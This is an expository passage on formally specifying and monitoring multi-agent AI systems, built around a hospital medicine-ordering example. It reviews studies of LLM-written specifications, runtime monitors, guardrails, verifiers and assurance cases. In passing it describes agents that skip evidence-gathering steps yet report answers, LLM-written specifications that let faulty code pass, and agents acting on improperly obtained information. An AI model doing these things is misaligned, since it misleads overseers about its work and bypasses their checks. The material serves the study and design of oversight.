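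Researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write rules for seven applications, five times each. Three of the applications were agent protocols, for selling digital goods, voting in a committee and conducting a formal argument. For six applications, the researchers ran the generated and hand-written rules on the same stream of events and compared when each fact held. In all six, at least one model's rules gave the same or almost the same results as the hand-written ones. The seventh application, clinical guidelines, had no event data, but the generated rules were nearly identical to the hand-written ones.

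The best language model was not always the same one. Claude was perfect on sales and voting, and GPT-5 on the argument protocol. The researchers could tell which had done best because they already had correct rules, which a hospital would not. The errors were also easy to miss:

- In the argument protocol, a concession should take effect if it is unobjectionable *or* nobody objects. Claude sometimes wrote "and", which made the rule too strict.
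- In the voting protocol, Gemini left out the rule that clears the votes before a new round, so old votes could count again. A similar omission in the hospital would leave an approval in force after P changed the dose.

The English descriptions also account for much of the success. They number the alternatives, state when each fact begins and ends, and give the language model advance notice of terms that come later. Someone had therefore already done most of the work that took the dressing robot's researchers ten weeks. genRTEC is good evidence that language models can translate exact English, but it doesn't show that they can clarify a vague description.

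Language models are less reliable at supplying what a text leaves out. *Know Your Limits* tested them on real contracts and found that they often relied on assumptions with no basis in the text. When translating the contracts into logic, they failed to recover the assumptions that the proofs needed, even when prompted to look for them.

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues reports much lower scores for translation into PDDL, a language that describes the actions available to a planner. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. This is weak evidence about current language models because the review covers work from 2022 onwards and gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, as each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

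#### Changing a protocol that is already formal

Language models do better when the input is a specification. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* presents Syntropy, a tool from July 2026 that rewrites one participant's part of a protocol as a *refinement*, a new version that still fits the other participants' parts. The protocol is written in session types, whose rules allow the new version to accept more kinds of message, send fewer kinds, or handle independent messages in a different order. For example, a program that collects updates from two clients may take them in either order. But if it stops accepting one client's updates while the other participants stay the same, the system can deadlock.

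Syntropy uses open language models that its developers trained to propose refinements. As a language model writes, a checker discards any partial refinement that cannot lead to a valid one, and another check examines the finished version. Across five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 95.6% to 99.5% of the results were valid.

These scores are high partly because nobody has to interpret any English. The original protocol determines what counts as correct, and software can enforce it at every step. But the guarantee covers only communication. If H's part allows it to send D either "approved" or "refused", a version of H that only sends "approved" is a valid refinement, because it sends fewer kinds of message. The hospital would have to forbid such a version separately.

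### Models of existing software

The hospital's agents will also use existing software, such as a stock database, and the formal model has to match what that software does. *SysMoBench* (2025) measures how well TLA+ models written by language models match real systems. The language model writes a TLA+ model from the system's source code. The benchmark then runs the software, splits the record of the run into single steps, and uses a model checker to test whether the TLA+ model allows each step.

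SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports May 2026 results for eleven language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, but even the latest leading models averaged only about 46% on conformance to the real software and 41% on the properties the system should satisfy.

Many of the errors came from repeating textbook descriptions instead of describing the actual software. When the researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm, it largely reproduced the specification in the appendix of the Raft paper. Claude Sonnet also modelled how servers elect a leader in ZooKeeper, a coordination service. The real software keeps only the latest vote from each server, but Claude's version kept them all, so it could count an old and a new vote from the same server. A specification of the hospital's stock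 database could likewise describe how such databases usually work instead of how this one works.

Better tools seem to help a great deal. Specula, an agent that reads the source code and carries out the whole modelling process, gets full marks on both conformance and properties. Its developers also run the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. The conformance test also covers only the steps that occur in the recorded runs. One recording contained no lock requests of a certain kind, so that part of the model was not tested.

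### Specifications of program code

Most measurements concern short programs, where researchers can run a specification on thousands of examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on writing specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. The models worked as agents, with a budget of $2.50 per problem and access to Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Contestants had designed some of the test cases to break each other's programs.

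A specification passed only if it accepted every valid input and correct output, and rejected every invalid input and wrong output. These are the scores with and without the requirement to reject:

| Language model | Accepts everything right | Also rejects everything wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 24.8–31.8% | 21.5–25.5% |

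Without the examples of incorrect behavior, GPT-5.3-Codex would have seemed nearly as good as Gemini. A hospital that tests its formulas only on orders that went well would similarly overestimate how good the formulas are.

Misunderstanding the problem explains few of the failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of these problems in Python. Unlike a program, which only has to produce a right answer, a specification has to exclude every wrong one.

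Scores also depend on how researchers test a specification. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported far lower scores, from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In this test, a language model has to prove that the specification accepts each correct example. Even with expert-written specifications, the best language model completed all these proofs for only 30.5% of the problems. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs as well as the quality of the specifications.

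#### When the code is wrong

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested how faulty code affects the specifications that language models write. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro 903 faulty C programs with the original requirements, without saying that the programs were faulty. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Verification against a faithful specification should fail, because the programs do not meet their requirements.

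Each language model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs (24% to 26%). The true figure may be higher, especially for GPT-5.5, because the automatic classification left 303 of that model's 727 syntactically valid specifications unclassified.

Together, the three language models wrote 185 specifications that let a faulty program pass. The researchers' method classed 74 of these as too weak and the other 111 as "misled", meaning they described the program's mistake as if it were the requirement. For example, if D's software kept approvals in force after a change of dose, a misled specification would require that behavior.

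The same study shows why a high pass rate can be a bad sign. When the code was correct, specifications passed verification more often if the language model saw only the code (22.7%) than if it also saw the requirement (18.5%). For example, one program counts the cells in a growing diamond using the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it defined each diamond in terms of the previous one, as the requirement does, and the verifier could not finish the proof.

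When a hospital writes its specification before building the system, the language model has no faulty code to copy. But the model can copy faults into the specification if the hospital adds a supplier's existing agent and asks the model to work out the specification from that agent's code.

### Using language models as judges

Language models can miss these errors when they check specifications. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong (26%). *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) requires two judges from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to agree that a Lean statement is faithful. This should help with errors that only one of the judges tends to overlook, but not with misreadings they share.

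*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, checks formulas with a round trip instead. A language model turns the requirement into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English again. A program then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, at least one step went wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the first formula is correct, because its errors can carry over into the second. For example, if the first formula wrongly lets an approval cover later changes, an accurate English translation will repeat the mistake, and so will the second formula. A pharmacist can still look for such errors by comparing the English translation with the original rule.

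Reference answers can be wrong too, so a language model that disagrees with one may be right. *Ground False* audited 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a mathematics benchmark, and judged 204 of them (56%) unfaithful, including 104 that were false.

### What is improving

Language models now make few syntax errors in TLA+, but this is not true of every specification language. In the study of faulty C programs, GPT-5.5 wrote syntactically valid specifications for 81% of the programs and GPT-5.4-mini for 54%. Of these valid specifications, 5% of GPT-5.5's and 17% of GPT-5.4-mini's let a faulty program pass. Specula's results suggest that access to the source code and a model checker can matter as much as the language model.

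Faithfulness improved much less in that study. GPT-5.5 wrote faithful specifications for 26.0% of the faulty programs and GPT-5.4-mini for 24.6%. Wang and colleagues also had the language models work from the requirement first and then revise their specifications over several rounds. Revision raised the number of successful specifications from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek, but lowered it slightly for GPT-5.5, from 256 to 251. GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse, apparently because it did not stop revising when it should have.

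This comparison used a large and a small language model with extended reasoning switched off, so it is weak evidence about the trend over time. None of these studies tested the strongest language models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. There is also less evidence on agent systems than on program code, and genRTEC's language models are older still.

Some errors will remain however good language models become. If the hospital has never decided whether an approval still applies after the dose changes, the answer is not in the text, and the model can only guess or ask.

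### Dividing the work

People should write the exact English description, because the best results for agent protocols started from one. For the hospital, pharmacists should decide what an approval covers, which numbers to use and what the system may assume about H. A language model can help by listing the points that a draft leaves open.

Language models can then write the formulas. The hospital should ask several different models to do this separately, without showing them any code for the part they are specifying. If their drafts differ, it can settle the difference by showing a pharmacist a trace that one draft allows and another forbids. For example, if Claude wrote "and" where GPT-5 wrote "or", such a trace would reveal the difference.

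If all the drafts share a mistake, comparing them will not reveal it. The pharmacists therefore also need to supply runs that every draft must reject, such as one in which D dispenses 10 mg on an approval for 5 mg. Language models can suggest more of these runs, as long as a pharmacist confirms that each one is wrong.

Once the pharmacists accept the formulas, language models can repair the design and write the proofs, since a model checker or proof assistant will catch their mistakes. But the repair loop must not be able to edit the accepted formulas or add assumptions. If the design cannot satisfy a formula, the loop should stop and show a pharmacist the trace that violates it.

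## Keeping the built system to its specification

Even after a model checker has found no errors in the hospital's design, the supplier can deliver software that behaves differently. Suppose the programmers speed up the medicine cabinet by having it remember each approval for ten minutes instead of looking it up every time. In the model, a withdrawal takes effect at once, but on the ward D can now keep dispensing for up to ten minutes after H withdraws an approval. Checking the model won't reveal this because, as Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) point out in *TLA-Verus*, TLA+ has no way to detect drift between a program and its specification.

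Engineers can prove that the code matches the design, generate the code from the specification, compare recorded runs with the model, or monitor the system while it runs. A hospital would probably use all of these methods on different parts of its system.

### Proving that the code matches the design

Refinement, which Event-B uses between versions of a model, also works between a model and a program. The engineers define a function *f* that turns each state of the program into a state of the model. They then prove two things:

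- *f* turns every starting state of the program into a starting state of the model.
- Whenever the program can move from *s* to *s′*, either the model can move from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*s′*), or the two are the same state.

Every run of the program, seen through *f*, is then a run of the model, so the program inherits the model's safety properties.

Approving an order is one step in the model but three in the software: H clicks a button, the database saves the approval, and the screen shows a tick. If *f* counts the order as approved once the database has saved the approval, the click and the tick change nothing in the model. If H then withdraws the approval and the database saves the withdrawal, the cabinet may still open because it keeps the earlier approval in memory for ten minutes. The model has no step in which the cabinet opens for an unapproved order, so the proof fails at that step.

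Formulas that use X ("at the next step") may not carry over to the program, because it can take several steps where the model takes one. The rule against double doses, G(dispense → X G ¬dispense), fails if `dispense` stays true for two program steps while a drawer slides open. Counting the doses and requiring G(doses ≤ 1) avoids this. Refinement also doesn't show that the program is useful, because if the model lets C refuse any order, a program that refuses every order refines it.

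Proofs of this kind are getting easier to produce. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on proofs about TLA+ specifications, suggests working down from a high-level design through several layers and proving that each refines the one above it. Strelbytska and colleagues translate TLA+ specifications into Verus, the verifier for Rust programs, where their language-model pipeline has produced machine-checked proofs of safety and liveness. They call this a first step towards detecting drift. More narrowly, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) uses refinement in Verus to link TLA+ definitions of concurrency faults to the programs that look for those faults in agents' recorded operations.

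Generating the code from the specification avoids a separate proof for each program, if the generator is correct. ZipperGen's projection does this for the messages between agents. Somebody still has to write the parts the specification leaves out, such as the driver for the cabinet's motor.

A team at Microsoft decided against both full proof and generated code for its Confidential Consortium Framework, the software behind a tamper-proof ledger service. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that the program already had 63,000 lines of C++ and that developers merged an average of 16 sets of changes a week. The team did not want to rewrite the program, and full verification needed too much time and expertise at the start. The team decided this before AI reduced the work needed for proofs, and a hospital starting a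 small new program for a cabinet lock could reasonably decide differently.

### Replaying real runs against the model

Howard and colleagues instead wrote a TLA+ model and tested whether runs of the real program were consistent with it. Their servers agree on a shared log using a protocol based on Raft, but changed so much that the team considered it an unproven algorithm. The team added this comparison to the automatic checks on code changes. Together with ordinary model checking, it found six subtle bugs in the design and code before they could affect users.

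*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) explains trace validation, which is similar to how SysMoBench scores machine-written models. Engineers add logging to the program and collect the events in one file. The model checker TLC then searches for a run of the model that matches the recorded events.

Suppose the hospital's log shows that H approved an order at 14:00 and withdrew the approval at 14:03, and that D dispensed at 14:05. No run of the model matches this log, so the check reveals that the cabinet kept the old approval. If the log leaves out withdrawals, TLC accepts the run if any sequence of withdrawals would make it fit the model. The run fits if H never withdrew the approval, so the faulty run passes. Recording less therefore makes the check less reliable and also makes TLC search more.

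A mismatch can also mean that the model is wrong. If a doctor opened the cabinet in an emergency, as the hospital's rules allow, but the engineers forgot to model this exception, they should correct the model. A match proves little about runs that nobody recorded. If no pharmacist withdrew an approval last month, the fault won't appear in that month's logs, so the engineers should withdraw some approvals as a test.

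Replaying traces is especially useful for language-model agents because they can skip a step and still answer correctly. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two runs that end in the same answer. In one, the agent searched the files and found evidence for the answer, and in the other it looked nothing up. C could report "no clashes" without opening the patient's list of allergies and be right most of the time. A test of C's answers would miss the skipped step, but checking the trace against a temporal formula would catch it without needing another language model as a judge.

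### A monitor with three states

A *monitor* is a program that checks a running system against its specification and reports or blocks violations. Engineers can automatically turn many safety formulas into monitors. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu published a method for this in 2002.

For one high-risk order, the approval requirement is (¬dispense) W approve. If the monitor receives one event at a time, it needs only three states:

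| Current state | H approves | D dispenses | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here are two runs, with the monitor's state after each event:

| First run | State | Second run | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| P proposes the order | Waiting | P proposes the order | Waiting |
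| C reports to H | Waiting | C reports to H | Waiting |
| H approves | Approved | D dispenses | Violated |
| D dispenses | Approved | H approves | Violated |

Both runs contain the same four events, so an auditor who only checked that every dispensed order had an approval would pass both. The monitor rejects the second run at its third event, and H's late approval doesn't reverse the rejection.

This monitor has the same loophole as its formula. Once it reaches "approved" it never leaves that state, so D could dispense 10 mg on an approval for 5 mg. If a new dose is meant to cancel the approval, the engineers change the formula. The new monitor then goes from "approved" back to "waiting" whenever P changes the dose.

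A monitor that only reads the log can report a violation only after the medicine has gone. To prevent the violation, the monitor has to receive D's request before the cabinet does, work out which state the request would lead to, and refuse it if that state is "violated". Like D, the monitor should take approvals from H's screen and not from C's messages. Two computers' clocks may differ by a few seconds, which is enough to make an approval and a dispensing appear in the wrong order, so D's request should include the number of the approval it relies on.

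Monitors need little computation because they follow one run at a time. Albayaydh and Zhao check messages between live agents this way, accepting less complete coverage than model checking in exchange for speed. Monitors catch only what they track, which is partly why some of Xia and colleagues' monitored runs still deadlocked.

### Violations that a monitor cannot prevent

The completion requirement is a liveness property, so a monitor can never report a violation, however long an order waits. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect a delay, but it still can't make H decide.

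The same difficulty arises when an agent must do something after an action. One set of office tasks requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a guardrail can block a write when an earlier step is missing, but it can't ensure that the agent later reads the file.

A plan can also be dangerous even when each step is acceptable. Suppose P cancels a patient's blood thinner, which needs no approval, and then orders a replacement, which does. H refuses the replacement because the dose is wrong. The monitor correctly keeps D from dispensing it, and every order has been settled, but the patient now has no blood thinner. To prevent this, someone has to check the whole plan before the first step, including what happens if H refuses.

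*ProbGuard* tries to predict violations before they happen. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot may turn on the stove and may go to fetch a parcel, but doing both can break the rule. ProbGuard uses a Markov chain built from past runs to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when this probability falls below a chosen threshold.

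### Measuring safe success

An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions, and an agent that ignores the rules may finish every task. In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend the *safe success rate*:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no rule broken / all tasks

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in ten of those 80. Its safe success rate is 70%. If a monitor blocks all ten violations and the agent gives up on those tasks, the rate is still 70%. Blocking raises the rate only if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish.

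The review's most encouraging figure comes from *ProbGuard*'s tests on simulated household tasks, where giving the agent a new prompt when the risk was high cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The review mistakenly gives this as a completion rate of 80.4%, but an agent that finished half its tasks without a monitor would finish about 40% with one. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

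*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, with a language model acting as a verifier that checked each action before it took effect. The verifier blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often relied on information they had not properly obtained, and after a block they rarely found an acceptable alternative.

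It would be easy to conclude that the verifier ruined the agents' work. The results without a verifier show otherwise:

| Language model and setting | Safe success without → with verifier | Unsafe success without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% → 0.6% | 21.2% → 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% → 4.7% | 28.0% → 20.7% |
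| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

Both are small open models, and they almost never succeeded safely in the first place. The 94% is also hard to interpret. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where unsafe successes hardly fell, although a verifier that stopped nearly every forbidden action should have prevented most of them. Sah and colleagues also describe the figure as a share of forbidden actions in one place and a share of episodes in another. Their evidence is clearer on the added computation, since the agents with verifiers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

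Dantas and colleagues give seven of nine claims, including those about *ProbGuard* and about blocking, their lowest grade of certainty, "very low", because the settings were narrow and the findings lack independent replication. The grade means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

The review also describes Agent-C, a tool that steers the language model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

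### Checking the plan as well as the steps

Soteria (He et al., November 2026) is too recent for the review. In this method, a language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions before it acts. A program verifier checks that the plan follows every rule and cannot get stuck. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels an airline booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. The language model can then repair a rejected plan, with up to eight retries. While the agent works, a monitor built from the same rules blocks forbidden actions, and the plan shows the agent what it can do instead.

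On 207 tasks with four language models, no run broke a formal rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, safe success on the airline tasks was 88%, compared with 52% with no guardrail and 56% with the best rival guardrail. The monitor and the plan each seem to contribute to these results. With GPT-5.4-mini, verified plans alone gave 50% safe success and 12 violations, and adding the monitor raised safe success to 60% with no violations.

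As in the Concordat tests, zero violations were guaranteed, because the same formulas controlled the monitor and defined a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence, though it was smaller on long office tasks, where safe success with Opus rose only from 11.6% to 18.6%. The tests involved one agent at a time, so a hospital would still have to check the protocol between its agents.

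Soteria's monitor also checks the verifier's assumptions. If a tool returns a result that its contract rules out, the run stops, because the proof about the plan relied on that contract. The hospital should also check its assumptions about H, and alert someone if H misses the four-minute limit for a decision, because the proof that orders meet their deadline then no longer applies.

### One specification from design to deployment

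Specifications tend to go out of date when they live in a separate document from the system. MAS-Lab, an open-source framework from June 2026, has the running system read its own specification. Augé, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Lab*, describe three layers:

- The specification lists the agents, their tools and language models, and who may pass work to whom. Budgets, approvals and other controls go in separate files, so a hospital could tighten them without touching the agents.
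- The runtime carries out the specification. It rejects any tool or handover that the specification doesn't list, and it applies the controls before an action leaves the agent.
- The labs run the same specification under test conditions, for example with a tool that fails on purpose.

The framework checks the structure of the specification before a run, enforces the specification during the run and analyses the trace afterwards. In one example, a travel-planning agent tries to query a route database, and a control requires a person's approval. When the person refuses, the runtime blocks the query, notifies the agent and records the refusal, so the trace shows why the query was not sent.

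Augé and colleagues tested whether adding such controls changed the agents' behavior when no intervention was needed. On six ordinary queries, the controls never intervened and the agents took the same steps as before. The checks took up 0.12% of the running time. The researchers replayed stored answers from the language model to make the comparison fair, so the test shows that the controls don't interfere but gives little evidence of how the agents would behave on new queries.

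MAS-Lab does not replace a model checker, because its checks before a run would not find a deadlock that depends on message order. The experiments ran only on local machines, and the developers have yet to add the components for full production use. MAS-Lab would be useful to a hospital mainly because any change to the agents or their controls appears as a change to a file, which can automatically start new checks.

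### What should trigger a new check

Agent systems change often, and repeating every check after every change would be too slow. Engineers need to know which results still hold after a change.

| Change | What still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model in C, or a new version | Proofs that allow for any verdict from C | C's miss rate, the safe success rate, and any monitor that learned from the old C's runs |
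| A new prompt for C | The same proofs | The same measurements, and whether the prompt still agrees with the specification |
| A new tool for D | Proofs about parts that the tool cannot affect | The model with the new action added, and whether the monitor can see the tool |
| A new agent | Contracts of the other agents, if their assumptions still hold | The protocol, the locks and the search for deadlocks |
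| A new human role | Proofs about the code, if the role needs no change to it | The hazards, the person's workload and beliefs, and every assumption about H |

Adding a new tool can invalidate a proof even if the code it covers is unchanged. For example, if D gains the ability to open a second cabinet, the monitor on the first cabinet will still report no problems.

A supplier may update the language model behind C without telling the hospital, so the contract should require a fixed version and notice of any replacement. The hospital can also run C every night on a set of old orders with known answers. This could reveal that C had changed, though it would not measure a miss rate of one in a thousand.

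Howard and colleagues made re-checking routine by adding it to the automatic process that ran their ordinary tests, for a product with a new version or patch every 11 days on average. This approach works for changes to code, prompts and tools. A change in people's work is easier to miss because it may leave every file unchanged. If the hospital lets a senior nurse approve orders at night using the pharmacist's screen, every formula still passes, because the model represents the approver only as H. But the nurse may have twenty patients to look after, and may not know that a new dose cancels an approval.

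## Arguing from a specification to trust in high-stakes use

When a nurse first approves orders at the pharmacist's screen, the hospital's proofs are still valid and its tests still pass, but they may no longer support the conclusion that the system is safe to use. To check whether they do, someone has to write down how that conclusion is meant to follow from the evidence.

### The assurance case

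An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "the ordering system is acceptably safe on adult wards with a pharmacist on duty", and divides it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. Because the stated use is part of the claim, this one does not cover orders that a nurse approves, even if the software works well.

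For a formally specified system, the argument is a chain of five links:

| Link | Main evidence | How it could fail in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards | Hazard analysis, past accidents, review by pharmacists | No requirement mentions the patient's identity |
| The formulas are faithful | Vacuity checks, mutation, traces that pharmacists have judged | An approval survives a change of dose |
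| The model matches the world | Replayed logs, measured miss rates, observation of real pharmacists | A nurse with twenty patients does H's job |
| The design satisfies the formulas | Model checking or proof | A deadlock needs more orders than the search allowed |
| The built system conforms to the design | Refinement proofs, trace validation, monitors | The cabinet remembers old approvals for ten minutes |

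Formal verification guarantees that a system behaves as specified, and only if the model of the system is right. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes the stronger claim that it guarantees systems "behave exactly as intended". The hospital needs the other links in the argument to show that its system does what its pharmacists intended.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes judging formal evidence by whether the proofs are sound, the tools are reliable, the verified model corresponds to the built system, the assumptions are traceable, and the critical properties are covered. A hospital could use these criteria as a checklist when a supplier advertises a "verified" agent.

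The link between requirements and hazards depends mostly on expert judgement. Two teams that analyse the hazards separately can roughly estimate how many both have missed. Suppose each team finds 20 hazards and 16 are on both lists. The second team found 80% of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about 80% of all hazards, which puts the total at 25. The two lists together contain 24, so about one is missing. This estimate is optimistic, because a hazard that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other.

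Language models can now write both proofs and assurance cases, but Lean's kernel checks only the proofs. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) therefore distinguishes AI-generated assertions from claims that someone has verified, and requires that people be able to inspect the evidence without relying on the AI that helped produce it.

### How the doubts add up

Suppose the hospital has proved both the design and the code, and has no doubt about either link. It has a 5% doubt that the requirements cover the hazards, a 2% doubt that the formulas are faithful and a 1% doubt that the model matches the world. (These figures are only illustrative.) The probability that at least one link fails cannot exceed the sum of the doubts:

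P(some link fails) ≤ 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08

So the hospital can be at least 92% confident in the whole argument, however the doubts are related. If they are independent, the confidence is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 92.2%. If they overlap completely, so that the formulas or the model is wrong only when a hazard is also missing, it is 95%.

More proof effort cannot raise any of these figures, because the hospital already has no doubt about the links that proofs support. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries ran to 180 million lines. Proofs of that length about the medicine cabinet would still leave the hospital's minimum at 92%. Halving the doubt about hazards would raise it to 94.5%.

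#### Adding a supervised trial

A 92% confidence in the argument does not mean that 8% of orders will harm someone. Suppose that, if every link holds, the probability of harm is at most one in a million per order. If a link fails, the argument sets no limit, so the worst case is

0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.08

This is absurdly pessimistic, since a hospital would soon notice if every order harmed a patient. A supervised trial makes that observation count. Suppose the system handles 3,000 orders and pharmacists, who check each one, find no harm. If a link has failed and the true probability of harm is *p*, such a trial has probability (1 − *p*)^3000. A large *p* would almost certainly have shown up, and a very small *p* does little damage. The worst value is about 1/3000, which still has a 37% chance of producing a clean trial. The probability that the next order causes harm is then at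 most about

(0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.37 × 1/3000) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.37) ≈ 0.000011

or one in 90,000. The argument alone could not rule out 8%, and a clean trial of 3,000 orders alone gives a 95% upper bound of only one in 1,000. The combined figure depends on the 92% being honest, on the trial orders resembling later ones, and on nobody changing the system in the meantime.

### Meriting trust and being trusted

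A system merits trust for a given use if a sound argument shows that it is acceptably safe for that use, but people can trust it, in the sense of relying on it, for any reason. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case and its operators trusted it, but it did not merit that trust. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

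Conversely, ward staff who distrust a sound ordering system may phone their orders to the pharmacy, where no agent checks them for clashes.

The conference paper *Position* argues that formal methods give stronger grounds for trust than intuition, bug finding or benchmarks. This is a reason to think a verified system merits more trust, but it does not show that people will trust the right parts of it. If the hospital puts a "formally verified" label on the screen, H may read C's reports less carefully, although nobody has verified C's judgement. The label could make the system less safe. A more useful message to pharmacists would be "Nothing can open the cabinet for a high-risk order until you approve it, but C misses some clashes."

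Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, that someone relying on a proof they did not produce needs good reason to believe that it concerns this system and not another. A hospital that buys a verified cabinet should therefore be able to run the proof checker itself and compare the installed code with the code in the proof.

### What regulators accept

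#### Aircraft software

Aviation has accepted formal evidence for more than a decade. In 2011 the standards body RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. It lets engineers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests, on three conditions:

- The notation has an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound, so it never reports that a property holds when it might not.
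- The engineers state and justify their assumptions.

They must still run tests on the real hardware, because a proof about a program does not show that the computer executes it correctly.

DO-333 covers only part of the chain, since software engineers receive the system's requirements from an earlier safety assessment. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why that assessment matters. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either crash, because the danger lay in the requirements and in the assumption about pilots.

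Engineers can also analyse small neural networks this way. Cofer (2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at a set minimum distance. Unlike C's question of whether an order is dangerous, both properties concern positions and directions, which engineers can write as inequalities.

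#### Autonomous systems

Existing rules often rely on a trained person to deal with whatever the designers did not foresee. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, consider what regulators could require when software takes over that role. They divide an autonomous system into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Hospital example |
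|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Low-level control | The cabinet's motor stops if a drawer jams |
| Rules | Follows rules that someone has written down | D waits for H's approval |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules conflict or do not cover the case | A patient's heart has stopped and no pharmacist answers |

Ordinary certification suits the reactions layer. For the rules layer, regulators can start from the rules that people in the same job already follow, which engineers can then formalise. The principles layer is the hardest to certify, because people first have to agree on the principles and their order of priority.

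The hospital can avoid certifying an agent's principles by not giving the agent decisions that require them. If emergencies are left to a doctor, for example, agent D needs only rules. But D then cannot help in an emergency when no doctor is there.

#### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU law. Software that proposes and dispenses medicines would very probably qualify.

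The provider must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Among other things, it has to cover:

- the system's intended purpose;
- its design specifications, including the main design choices and assumptions;
- how the provider tested it, and with what results;
- how the provider manages risks;
- the measures for human oversight.

The Act does not require a formal specification, but a hospital's supplier could use one for much of this documentation. The formulas, the assumptions about H and the model checker's reports already contain the information required under several of the headings.

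The Act also requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override its decisions and stop it. Engineers can formalise the last two. A supplier that documents "the pharmacist can stop any order" should first check ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬dispense, which failed for approved orders in the small game between H and D. The supplier also needs studies with real pharmacists, because no formula shows that H understands C's limits.

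As adopted, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. A hospital needs to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system. Whichever date applies, it makes sense to ask for the documentation when buying, since a supplier cannot easily reconstruct its assumptions two years later.

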